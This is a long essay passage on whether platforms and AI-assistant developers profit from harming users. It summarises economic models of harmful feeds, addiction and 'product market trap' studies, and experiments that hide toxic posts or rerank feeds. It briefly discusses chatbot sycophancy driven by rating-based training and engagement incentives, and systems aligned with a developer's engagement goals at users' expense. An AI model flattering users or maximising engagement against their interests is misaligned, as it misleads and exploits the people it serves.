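Firms want customers who stay for years, and people who regret using a product may leave it. Smith, Jayne and Burke (2022) warn in *Recommender Systems and Algorithmic Hate* that users' dislike of an algorithm can reduce satisfaction and retention. A profit-seeking firm therefore has some of the same reasons to look after its users as an altruistic one. Most firms also have both imperfect measurements and a financial interest in engagement. One could conclude that honest error and profitable harm differ only in degree.

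Wanting to keep customers can restrain a firm considerably. Suppose half the users in the earlier example have something better to do with their time, so W is 1.4 for them instead of 1. They will quit once the average session contains more than about 0.7 unwanted items. If the firm stops just short of that point, it keeps everyone, and sessions average about 10.7 items. If it continues until the remaining users are watching 15 items each, the average across all the original users is only 7.5, so even a firm that cares only about total use would choose the milder product.

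But the firm stops adding moreishness at the point where users would leave, not at the level that is best for them. At that point the busier half gain nothing from their visits, and the others gain 4.3 instead of the 5 they would get without any moreishness. The firm's need to keep users also protects them only from harms they notice. Smith and colleagues observe that people who don't know a system is harming them will not come to dislike it for that reason.

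A firm can be partly mistaken and partly self-interested, but mistake and self-interest are easier to tell apart once the firm learns about the harm and what removing it would cost.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) proposes a dividing line of this kind for AI assistants that people use over long periods. It starts from fiduciary duties, the obligations of people such as trustees who exercise power over someone else's interests. In Lange's account, using an imperfect measure of satisfaction is at first a failure of competence. It can become a failure of loyalty when the developer knows that the measure is failing users but leaves it uncorrected because fixing it would reduce engagement.

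The same distinction is useful for social networks, although Lange does not extend his argument to them. Suppose a firm learns that a third of its viewing time is unwanted. If it removes the unwanted viewing and accepts the loss of revenue, it was probably making an honest mistake. If it keeps the unwanted viewing to protect revenue, "misalignment" no longer describes the relation between the firm and its algorithm well, because the firm has chosen what the algorithm does.

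A firm's response to a harm reveals its motives only when the fix costs it money. Any sensible firm would remove a harm if doing so were free, so a long list of free improvements is little evidence of its motives. If a firm leaves in place a harm it could remove for free, the likely explanation is neglect. Outside pressure also complicates the judgement, because a firm that expects a large fine may find it cheaper to give up the revenue.

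A firm may also have a good reason to reject a fix. The evidence of harm may be weak, or the fix may remove something that users value. In the example where moreish content was also more enjoyable, reducing moreishness from 0.5 to zero would have left the user worse off. Refusing a fix counts against the firm only if the firm has good evidence that the fix would benefit users overall.

The most awkward case is a firm that avoids finding out whether its product harms users. Lange argues that developers have a duty to know, so a firm that could detect a growing harm but doesn't look for it has already failed its users. If the firm says monitoring would be too expensive, he would have independent reviewers examine its cost estimates and give them authority to publish what they find.

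Lange would act before a firm fails this test. A trustee who invests a client's money in a venture from which the trustee personally profits has done wrong even if the investment succeeds. By the same reasoning, a developer that lets its own interest in engagement shape an assistant has a conflict of interest before anyone comes to harm. This standard is easier to apply because nobody has to prove what the firm knew. But firms whose products happen to serve people well could also fail it, so it can't be used to identify which firms are profiting from harm.

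### Aligned with the operator, against the user

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that a system is aligned only relative to some principal, meaning a person or group whose goals it is supposed to serve. So it can be well aligned with one principal and misaligned with another.

LaCroix separates misalignment over objectives from misalignment over principals. Predictive policing is an example of misaligned objectives. A police force wants to know where crime will happen, but the system learns from arrest records, which largely reflect where officers have patrolled before. Better records of crime would serve the force's own purpose. Harm as mechanism is a case of misalignment over principals, which arises when a system serves one group's goals at another's expense. This kind of misalignment can persist even if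 the objective is exactly what the first group wants.

Much alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Success would prevent failures such as a chatbot making threats. But if a developer wants to maximise the time users spend, and compulsive use increases it, a system that follows the developer's intentions more faithfully could be worse for its users. An evaluation that checks only whether the system does what its developer asked would count the more faithful system as an improvement.

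Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with the user rather than tell the truth, may come from both flawed training and commercial incentives. Lange traces it partly to training on human ratings, because raters reward agreement whatever the firm's business model. Where revenue depends on attention and retention, the developer has a further reason to steer users towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. Better training could remove the flattery that the developer never wanted, but the developer would still have the commercial incentive when it next decided how the chatbot should behave.

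Users can try to align a system with their own interests. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who decides whether to engage with an algorithm but not how long to continue. The algorithm is openly designed to increase engagement. For example, a person may want calm music while working but get drawn into songs by a favourite singer. The algorithm recommends the singer because the person listens for longer. The user can change the recommendations by refusing those songs, but gives up some immediate enjoyment each time.

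Suppose that calm music is worth 10 to this user and the singer is worth 8, and that other listeners' habits push the algorithm towards the singer. In Shirali's model, refusing is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead:

required foresight = 10/(10 − 8) = 5 interactions

A user with less foresight gives in, listens to the singer, and ends up serving the algorithm's goal. The closer the two options are in value, the more foresight the user needs.

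A button for signalling disinterest makes the task easier, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. If pressing it lowers the user's utility by 1 and the singer's songs hold them twice as long as calm music, the required foresight falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. But the operator decides whether to provide the button and whether its algorithm responds to it.

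## Why would a firm keep a harm that its users would rather avoid?

A firm that makes its customers worse off risks losing them, so it has a reason to fix the product. That reason is weak if many users overlook the harm, know about it but can't stop using the product, or would feel left out if they quit while their friends stayed. Economists have modelled how many such users it takes before a harm becomes profitable, and have run experiments to find out how common such users are.

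### How much harm a platform without rivals would choose

*Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2025; revised in 2026 as *Addictive Platform Design*) models platforms that each choose what share of their feed is harmful. Harmful content is defined as content that lowers users' welfare but makes them spend longer on the platform. Users see the harmful share, h, which runs from 0 to 1, and decide whether to join. Those who join then decide how long to stay.

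In the paper's example, a user who spends time e on the platform gets:

utility = [ηh + θ(1 − h)] × e + (1 − h) − δh − γe²

Each unit of time brings enjoyment of η from harmful content and θ from the rest. The term (1 − h) is a benefit of harmless content regardless of time spent, δh is the damage from harmful content, and γe² is the loss from giving up other activities.

To keep the arithmetic simple, let η = 2, θ = 1, γ = 0.5 and δ = 3. The best length of stay is then e = 1 + h, so a feed of nothing but harmful content holds users twice as long as a feed with none. Their utility is:

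true utility = (1 + h)²/2 + 1 − 4h

Informed users, whom the paper calls rational, join only if the value of joining, after subtracting the damage δh, is at least 0, the value of staying away. Naive users leave out only the damage when they decide whether to join, so they expect a value of (1 + h)²/2 + 1 − h. Once they join, both kinds of user stay equally long, because δh doesn't depend on time spent.

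| Harmful share (h) | Time per user | True utility | Utility a naive user expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.78 | 1.53 |
| 0.55 | 1.55 | 0 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |

Suppose that revenue is proportional to the total time users spend. A platform without rivals has two sensible choices. It can raise the harmful share to about 0.55, the most that informed users will accept, and keep everyone. Or it can show only harmful content, lose the informed users, and hold the naive ones for 2 units of time each. Giving up the informed users pays if:

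2 × (1 − informed share) > 1.55

The platform does better without informed users when they are fewer than about 22% of the total. If they are 10%, it gets 1.8 from naive users alone, which is more than it would get by keeping everyone. If they are 40%, it would get only 1.2 from naive users alone, so it keeps everyone. Keeping informed users spares naive ones the worst feed, but nobody gains from joining, because the platform adds harmful content until the benefit is gone.

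The 22% depends on the numbers in the example. In Banchio and colleagues' charts, a fully harmful feed raises time spent by only a third, and the platform stops ignoring informed users when they are only about 8% of the total. Neither figure is an estimate for a real platform.

The formula also doesn't make the damage a source of revenue. If the damage could be removed without making the content less engaging, naive users would stay just as long and informed users would accept more of the content. By the removal test, the damage would be a side effect of profitable content. Harm is a mechanism only when content keeps people on the platform by harming them, as when it makes them scroll compulsively. Banchio and colleagues include such content in their definition, along with divisive posts that cause anxiety and idealised images that invite social comparison.

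### When competition helps users and when it hurts them

A rival gives informed users somewhere else to go. Suppose that 40% of users are informed, that the rival is weaker than the dominant platform, and that naive users always prefer the dominant one. The 40% figure is loosely based on evidence, cited by Banchio and colleagues, that up to 60% of social media users have self-control problems. To keep its informed users, the dominant platform must offer them as much as the rival could offer if it carried no harmful content.

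| Utility from a rival with no harmful content | Harmful share at which the dominant platform keeps informed users | Its total time if it keeps everyone | Its total time from naive users alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0.55 | 1.55 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| 0.92 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.20 |

As the rival improves up to 0.92, the dominant platform cuts harmful content, and every user's utility rises from 0 to 0.92. Beyond that point, keeping informed users requires a feed with so little harmful content that the platform would earn more by showing naive users nothing but harmful content.

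If it always did so, however, the rival could add harmful content too, and the dominant platform could then win informed users back with a moderately harmful feed. Neither platform can settle on a fixed choice, so in the model both vary their harmful share at random. The dominant platform sometimes shows only harmful content and otherwise chooses a share between 0.2 and 0.55. No user gets more than 0.92, and naive users sometimes get −1. A policy such as making it easier for people to move their data would therefore leave users worse off if it raised the rival's worth from 0.92 to 1.2.

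Banchio and colleagues prove a more general version. As long as the dominant platform has any advantage, users are better off when they all join it than in any outcome, under the same conditions, where some join the rival. When informed users leave the dominant platform, it no longer has a reason to limit harmful content. They then have no good alternative to the rival, which can add harmful content until they barely benefit from joining.

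The effect of competition depends on how many users are informed:

- Below 22% in the example, a rival makes no difference to users' welfare. The dominant platform shows only harmful content with or without a rival, and informed users get 0 either way.
- Slightly above 22%, competition hurts. With 25% informed, a platform without rivals gets 1.55 by keeping everyone and 1.50 from naive users alone, so it holds back. A rival worth 0.5 would cut the first figure to 1.35, and the dominant platform would sometimes switch to a fully harmful feed.
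- When enough users are informed, competition helps, because the dominant platform cuts harmful content to keep them.

Competition can remove the harm entirely only if the platforms are equally good and many users are informed. Suppose two identical platforms show no harmful content and split the users evenly, so that each gets 0.5 units of total time. If one switched to a fully harmful feed, it would attract all the naive users and lose all the informed ones. With these numbers, the switch would be profitable unless at least 75% of users were informed.

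In the model in *Addictive Platforms*, a paper in *Management Science*, a platform can make its service more addictive, which makes it less worthwhile to join but makes each extra minute more rewarding. When attention is scarce, more competition leads platforms to do this in order to take attention from one another. A firm in that position may be more willing to accept a restriction if its rivals must accept it too.

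These results don't justify monopoly. Banchio and colleagues warn that a dominant platform may reduce innovation and discourage new firms. They suggest combining competition policy with warnings that make more users informed and with limits on harmful content. They also suggest that stronger competition may not help in the contest between Instagram and TikTok, with its young users, but offer this as an illustration and have not measured it.

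### Creators who make what the ranking rewards

In these models, a platform controls its harmful share directly. On a real social network, users and professional creators make most of the content, and they have a reason to make whatever the algorithm promotes. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for recommendations. Each creator can improve a post's quality, which takes a lot of effort, or add tricks such as a sensational headline, which take little. Both raise engagement, but users dislike the tricks and won't look at a post that would leave them worse off.

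In one version of the model:

engagement = quality + clickbait

user's utility = quality − clickbait/t + α

Here t is the user's tolerance for clickbait and α is what a post is worth to them if its creator makes no effort. Let both equal 1, and suppose clickbait costs nothing to add. A creator with a post of quality 0.5 can add 1.5 units of clickbait before users refuse to look at it. With that much clickbait, the post's engagement is 2 and its value to the user is zero. A creator who added less would lose the recommendation to a rival with equally good work and more clickbait, so every creator adds as much as users will accept.

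Now suppose the platform recommends posts at random. Creators have no reason to invest in quality, but no reason to add clickbait either, and users get a utility of 1 from each plain post. Ranking by engagement is therefore worse for users than choosing at random, even though it leads creators to invest more in quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove this whenever users have the same tolerance and would get some utility from a post made without effort. When tolerance varies, either method can be better for users.

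Quality and clickbait should tend to appear together, because a better post can carry more clickbait before people refuse it. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users who had rated posts from their own feeds. Posts whose authors seemed angrier had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the personalised feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak support for the model, since likes were the measure of quality and people may like a post because it is angry.

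Ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality. If users differ widely in their tolerance for clickbait, a creator must choose which group to aim at, because a post with enough clickbait to win one group will put off a less tolerant one. Each creator can expect to win only a small audience, and so has little reason to put much effort into quality. Ranking by quality makes all creators compete for the whole audience, and the better posts that result can produce more engagement in total. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for two creators, many distinct groups of users, and clickbait that takes no effort to add. If all users have the same tolerance, ranking by engagement produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality.

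A firm could therefore keep a harm that isn't profitable in the long run. With the posts that exist today, ranking by engagement produces the most engagement, and a short A/B test would confirm it. The benefit of ranking by quality would appear only after creators changed what they make, which they won't do for a test on 1% of users. The firm would also need to measure quality, which is harder to observe than clicks, although Immorlica and colleagues suggest that occasional ratings from users might be enough.

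### How many users overlook the harm or can't escape it

The platform models assume that harmful content raises engagement, and researchers have tested this assumption by hiding toxic posts from real users. The models also assume that many people use a product more than is good for them, or join it despite the harm.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, summarise an experiment that they ran in 2020 and first reported in *Digital Addiction* (2021). About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The experiment had two parts:

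- To test for habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that earlier use had been feeding later use.
- To test for self-control problems, they let some participants set daily limits that would block an app. Nobody had to set one, but 89% did, and use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants would pay $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three more weeks. People with no trouble stopping would have little reason to pay for a limit.

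Allcott and colleagues estimate, using an economic model fitted to these results, that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This excess use is less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%, so the latter group must account for over a quarter of the total excess.

If every minute carries the same amount of advertising, 31% of the advertising revenue from these people depends on their self-control problems. The estimate includes self-control problems that the platforms did not create, so it does not measure the revenue from harm that the platforms cause.

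The participants volunteered through Facebook advertisements. The researchers guided them through setting their limits, which probably made the limits more effective. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became so popular. When Allcott and colleagues reweight the sample to resemble the US population, the estimated effect of self-control problems grows.

Many of these participants knew they had a problem, since they paid for a limit, but they still consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps in future. Banchio and colleagues point out that the platform profits equally whether people overlook a harm or know about it but can't act on that knowledge. The difference does matter for the remedy, because a warning helps only those who didn't know.

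People who overuse a product can still be better off with it than without it. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year in the United States. They cite estimates that a single social media platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users.

Such estimates usually ask what people would need to be paid to give up a platform while everyone else keeps it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students a further question: what would it be worth to them if everyone at their university stopped together? The researchers told the students that real offers might follow, so they had a reason to answer honestly. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, report these averages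 for four weeks without each platform:

| Scenario | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student stops | Would need to receive $55 | Would need to receive $47 |
| The researchers ask other participants to stop too | Would need to receive $39 | Would need to receive $37 |
| All participants at the university stop | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average user would therefore pay for the platform to disappear, but would need to be paid at least about $50 to quit it on their own. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap: people feel pressure to use a product because others do, even though they would prefer that it didn't exist. Among users who wanted the platform gone, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

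Users' valuations varied considerably around the average. When all participants would stop together, 46% of Instagram users and 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the platform, but many others still valued it. When asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, which is hard to reconcile with the 60%. The students may also feel more social pressure than older adults. Some of the researchers founded a company that helps groups of people take time away from social media together, so they have a commercial interest in the finding.

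For these users, the harm is part of how the business model works, because the discomfort of being left out brings them to the platform. A firm can then gain users by making things worse for people who stay away. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that people without an account cannot see comments on TikTok or full threads on X. Firms may have other reasons for these restrictions, such as preventing automated copying.

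The trap also means that a platform doesn't need naive users to profit from harm. Banchio and colleagues extend their model to a case where everyone is informed but fear of missing out, addiction or the cost of switching ties some users to the dominant platform, and the main results are the same. If enough users can't leave, the platform concentrates on them and shows more harmful content.

Gambling provides more direct evidence on where the money comes from, because operators record what each customer loses. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* (2024) reports that, among online accounts in the United Kingdom, the top 1% of customers provided 37.4% of revenue and the top 10% provided 79.0%. But heavy spending doesn't prove harm. The study cites research in which only 7–12% of gamblers who exceeded proposed spending limits experienced harm.

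A 2023 review, *Gambling consumption and harm*, covers six studies that compare spending with signs of a gambling problem. In all six, spending was highly concentrated among people at moderate risk or with a gambling problem. In one, by Grönroos and colleagues, problem gamblers were 2.8% of gamblers and accounted for 18.8% of spending. If they had spent as much per person as other gamblers, total spending would have been about 16% lower.

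That 16% is only a rough guide to how much revenue depends on the harm. Some of these people might have gambled heavily even without a gambling problem, and studies that observe people at a single time can't separate cause from effect. Most of the biggest spenders in that study were not problem gamblers. Still, an operator that cured every gambling problem among its customers would probably lose a substantial part of its income.

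### When lost users outweigh added minutes

Firms can reply that harm is bad for business in the end, because unhappy users leave. Whether that is true depends on how many leave, how soon, and how much revenue they bring. Suppose that a harmful change raises the time spent by each remaining user by a fraction g and drives away a fraction L of users. If all users are equally valuable, total time rises only if:

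(1 − L) × (1 + g) > 1, or equivalently L < g/(1 + g)

A change that raises time per user by 10% therefore pays if it drives away fewer than about 9% of users. In the platform example, raising the harmful share from 0.55 to 1 increases time per user by 29%, so it pays if fewer than 22% leave.

Users are rarely equally valuable to a firm. In the British gambling data, the bottom 90% of customers provided only 21% of revenue, so an operator could lose half of them and only about a tenth of its revenue. Losing the top 1% would cost it more than three times as much. A firm therefore loses most when a harm drives away its heaviest users, but these users may also find it hardest to leave.

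A firm may also keep a harmful change because its losses come later than its gains. Suppose that 2% of a platform's users quit each month, so the average user stays for 50 months. A harmful change raises time spent by 10% but also raises the quitting rate to 2.5%, which cuts the average stay to 40 months. The firm then gets 12% less time from the average user over their whole stay. But after two weeks, an A/B test would show time per user up by 10% and only about one extra user in 400 gone. If the firm tracked a fixed group of users, their cumulative time would be 7% ahead after a year and would not fall behind for almost four years. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's figures would have good reason to keep the change.

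In this example, a firm that looked far enough ahead would drop the change out of self-interest. If the quitting rate rose only to 2.1%, even a patient firm would gain by keeping the change, because the average stay would fall by about 5% while time spent rose by 10%. So a firm has a financial reason to drop a harm that drives some users away only if the quitting rate rises by a larger proportion than time spent. The rise must be larger still if the firm values money now over money later.

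The student experiment suggests that users are also more likely to leave if their friends do. TikTok users needed $55 to stop using the app alone, but $39 when the researchers were asking other participants to stop too. A platform that has lost few users could therefore lose many quickly once groups of friends start to leave.

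## Do experiments show that harm produces engagement?

Economic models of profitable harm assume that harmful content keeps people on a platform longer. To test this, researchers have to remove harmful content and measure whether people use the platform less. Most public argument is about a different claim, that using social media makes people unhappy or hostile. Testing that claim requires having people use the platform less and measuring how they feel.

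Only evidence that harm raises engagement is directly relevant to the removal test. A study could prove that social media makes people depressed without showing that the firm earns anything from their depression.

### Hiding toxic posts

The most direct test so far took place in the summer of 2022. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension. It worked on desktop computers, on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube:

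1. For two weeks, the extension only recorded what people saw and did.
2. Software then gave each post and comment a toxicity score, which estimates the fraction of readers who would call it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.
3. For the next six weeks, the extension hid everything that scored above 0.3 from a randomly chosen half of the participants.

The extension usually hid a post within half a second, and the posts below moved up to fill the gap. It removed 6.6% of what the platforms tried to show, which cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

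The extension edited each page after it had loaded and sent no data to the platform, so the recommenders had little chance to adapt. Before its edits, the content that the platforms offered the two groups remained about equally toxic, with average scores of 0.063 and 0.064. The mix of topics also stayed nearly the same, so the experiment came unusually close to changing only the toxicity of what users saw.

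| Change per user per day | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −1.3 minutes (9%) | No clear change | −0.6 minutes (7%) |
| Separate visits | No clear change | −1.4 | −0.9 |
| Ads shown | −2.3 (27%) | −0.6 (6%), weak evidence | Not measured |
| Clicks to open comments | −0.6 (24%) | −0.6 (13%) | Not measured |

On Facebook, the number of ads people saw fell three times as much, in percentage terms, as the time they spent there. Facebook places ads between the posts in the feed, and people scrolled past about a quarter fewer posts. At $6.72 per thousand showings, the average American price in 2022, showing a user 2.3 fewer ads a day would cost Facebook about 1.5 cents a day, or between $5 and $6 a year.

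A feed with less harmful content might let a platform charge advertisers more. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues say causal evidence is lacking but suspect the effect is small. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, many advertisers worried about appearing beside offensive content. The average price of showing an ad a thousand times on Twitter fell from $1.75 to $0.68 in 2023, but rose to $2.23 in 2024.

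Likes and posts changed little. People seem to have read and clicked more when toxic content was present, without publicly endorsing it. A platform that measured only likes could miss the effect.

The overall result across the three platforms is less certain than the Facebook result. An index that combines time, ads, clicks and other measures fell by 0.054 standard deviations, which is small compared with the usual variation in use. The narrower index that the team had registered in advance fell by 0.032. After accounting for the similarity between one person's days, a drop as large as 0.054 would occur by chance between 5% and 10% of the time, while the drop on Facebook still passes the usual 5% standard.

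The experiment also had no comparison group for which the extension hid harmless posts at random, so some of the drop could come from losing posts of any kind. The team replies that changing an optimised feed does not always reduce use, citing an earlier Facebook experiment in which showing people less content from like-minded sources did not change their time on the site.

Participants spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other networking and messaging sites, mostly other social networks such as Reddit. This offset most of the drop in their time on the three platforms. If only one firm hides toxic posts, it may therefore lose attention to its rivals. It would probably lose less if they all hid such posts too.

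When people saw fewer toxic posts, the average toxicity of their own posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. If a platform hid toxic posts from everyone, its users would probably write fewer of them, so both the fall in toxicity and the loss of engagement could be larger than in the experiment.

### Whom does a toxic post harm?

Hiding a toxic post also hides any news, humour or company it provided, and people may have used Facebook less because they missed those things. The same team ran a survey experiment with 4,120 Americans to find out whether toxic posts can attract people while making them worse off.

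Participants practised transcribing social media posts for a possible paid task. One of the practice posts came in a toxic or a milder version. Some people saw a statement of hatred for Black people, for example, while others saw the same sentence about Mondays. Another pair compared a crude insult with a polite way of telling someone they were wrong. The researchers then recorded two things:

- whether people clicked to read the comments, which earned them nothing and took up their time
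- how much they would want to be paid to transcribe 100 similar posts, as a measure of how unpleasant they found the posts

Toxicity raised the chance of a click by 6.1 percentage points, or 18% of the average. The hateful post accounted for most of this, raising the chance by 9.4 points. People who saw it also asked for $0.62 more to do the longer task, on top of an average of about $13, and rated the posts as less entertaining. The crude insult did not change how much money people asked for, and they found it more entertaining than the polite version.

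The hateful post therefore fits the pattern that critics describe, in which people give more attention to something they would rather avoid. But the evidence for the higher price is weak, and it disappears when the researchers exclude the pilot study's participants. The May 2026 revision of the paper's abstract keeps the finding about clicks but no longer mentions welfare.

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and tracked anxiety and depression in 664 people using standard questionnaires. Symptoms rose by 0.15 standard deviations, although the researchers had expected that a less hostile feed might help. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either condition rose by 12 percentage points. Symptoms were still higher six weeks after that.

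This experiment did include a group from which the extension hid random posts. Their mental health did not change, so the effect seems to come from losing toxic posts in particular. The clearest accompanying change was a rise in loneliness of 0.34 standard deviations. The harm was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary acquaintances, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where topics matter more than personal ties. The researchers suggest that an angry post by a friend, or by someone on the same political side, also shows readers what the people around them care about.

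The result comes from one fairly small group of desktop users, and other evidence doesn't clearly support it. The survey at the end of the 2022 experiment detected no effect on well-being, though only about half of the participants answered it. If the result is correct, toxic posts produce engagement partly by providing companionship that readers value, so the fall in use in 2022 would not show that Facebook had been profiting from harm to its readers.

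Toxic posts can harm people other than their readers. A post may hurt the person it insults while thousands of people stay to read the argument. The hostility then contributes to revenue even if the readers are better off for seeing it. Any claim that a firm profits from hostility therefore has to specify who is harmed.

### What an engagement ranking selects

If hostility holds attention, an algorithm that ranks posts by predicted engagement should learn to select hostile ones. Early evidence was only correlational. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found that posts about political opponents got more engagement, and called for experiments to establish the cause. Angry posts may get more engagement because the people who write them have more followers, or followers who share more of everything.

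*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two feeds for each of 806 Twitter users. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in a mixed order, so they did not know which feed each tweet came from.

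Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm's choices differed as follows, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the writer | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 |

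The last two rows come from the published version of the audit. Users said they liked the algorithm's choice of tweets slightly better overall, but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people spend more time on the algorithmic feed, so they spent more time on the feed whose political tweets they liked less.

The researchers also built a third feed from the same tweets, using the ten each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Many users apparently welcome some of the hostility that critics want platforms to remove, so a platform that ranked by what people asked for could still spread it. The third feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them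 picked by the engagement algorithm, so a full-scale version might look different.

A more recent audit suggests how an algorithm could favour unwanted content. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users about their values and used a language model to label the values expressed by posts in their feeds. Posts from followed accounts tended to match the user's values (average correlation 0.30). Among those posts, the ones the algorithm promoted tended to go against the user's values (correlation −0.15).

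Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that matched users' values. Replies followed this pattern much less, and Democrats' replies went slightly more often to posts that clashed with their values. An algorithm that weights replies heavily could therefore learn to show people posts they want to argue with, as with the post that insulted cyclists. The evidence on individual behaviour is thin, with only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested this explanation causally.

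*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an earlier study in which Twitter and outside academics randomly assigned about two million users to different feeds. The researchers found that Twitter's algorithm favoured politicians and news sources on the right over those on the left, but they found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups.

These audits show what an engagement-based algorithm selects. They do not show how much engagement a platform would lose by selecting something else.

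### Changing the ranking

Researchers can measure that loss by reordering people's feeds. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X during the 2024 American election campaign (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence. For a week, some of the 1,256 participants saw far fewer posts with at least four of these signs, others saw more, and control groups saw their usual feeds.

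People who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and less angry and sad while scrolling. People who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder, and more angry and sad while scrolling.

According to the 2024 version of the paper, measures of engagement, including time on X, visits, likes and reposts, did not change significantly in either direction. Hostile political posts also drew no more engagement than other political posts, which counts against the idea that X needs this kind of hostility to hold users' attention.

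But a week was too short to measure engagement precisely. People who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in their control group. People who saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07%, compared with 0.52% in their control group. Both differences are in the direction critics would predict and would matter to a firm if they were real, but people varied so much that the differences could be due to chance.

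A much larger experiment followed from September 2024 to February 2025. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used an extension to change the feeds of volunteers on Facebook, X and Reddit. Its 9,386 participants saw either the usual ranking or one of five alternatives:

- One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- One did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
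- One replaced some political posts with posts that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- One replaced them with posts that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value.
- One added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics.

Taken together, the alternatives cut daily time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but raised it on X by 0.32 minutes. They narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms could still make improvements for society without losing engagement. Google's Jigsaw unit built the tools behind the first two rankings and helped fund those parts of the study.

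The three experiments changed different things, which may explain some of their differences:

| Experiment | Time on Facebook | Time on Twitter or X |
|---|---|---|
| Hide toxic posts for six weeks | Fell | No clear change |
| Push hostile political posts down for a week | Not tested | No clear change |
| Promote constructive posts or news for six months | Fell | Rose |

Hiding a post comes closest to the removal test. Promoting a better post in its place tests whether the firm has a harmless alternative that earns as much. The result on X suggests that such alternatives may exist. Both approaches reduced use on Facebook.

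None of the three experiments shows that people would spend much less time on Twitter or X if it showed less hostility. Hiding toxic posts there did reduce the number of visits and, less certainly, the number of ads people saw. The volunteers used desktop browsers, but most people use social media on phones, where results might differ.

People shown the alternative rankings also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. The rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes accounted for most of this, perhaps because news can be upsetting and people dislike posts that contradict them. The ranking that moved insults and outrage down did not significantly worsen people's experience, and it was one of the two that clearly reduced polarisation on their own.

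### Harms other than hostility

The experimental evidence is best for hostile content because software can find and hide it. Researchers cannot hide a craving or envy in the same way, and the evidence on other harms is much more uneven.

Allcott and colleagues found that people used apps less once they could set limits, which is indirect evidence that compulsion increases engagement. But their experiment did not isolate how much of that compulsion comes from the apps themselves. A more direct test would remove the features that make an app compulsive, keep the app as useful as before, and measure how much people still used it.

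In the Facebook experiment that reduced content from like-minded sources, people spent as much time on the site as before. This is some evidence that Facebook did not need the extra like-minded content to hold people's attention, whatever harm political echo chambers may do.

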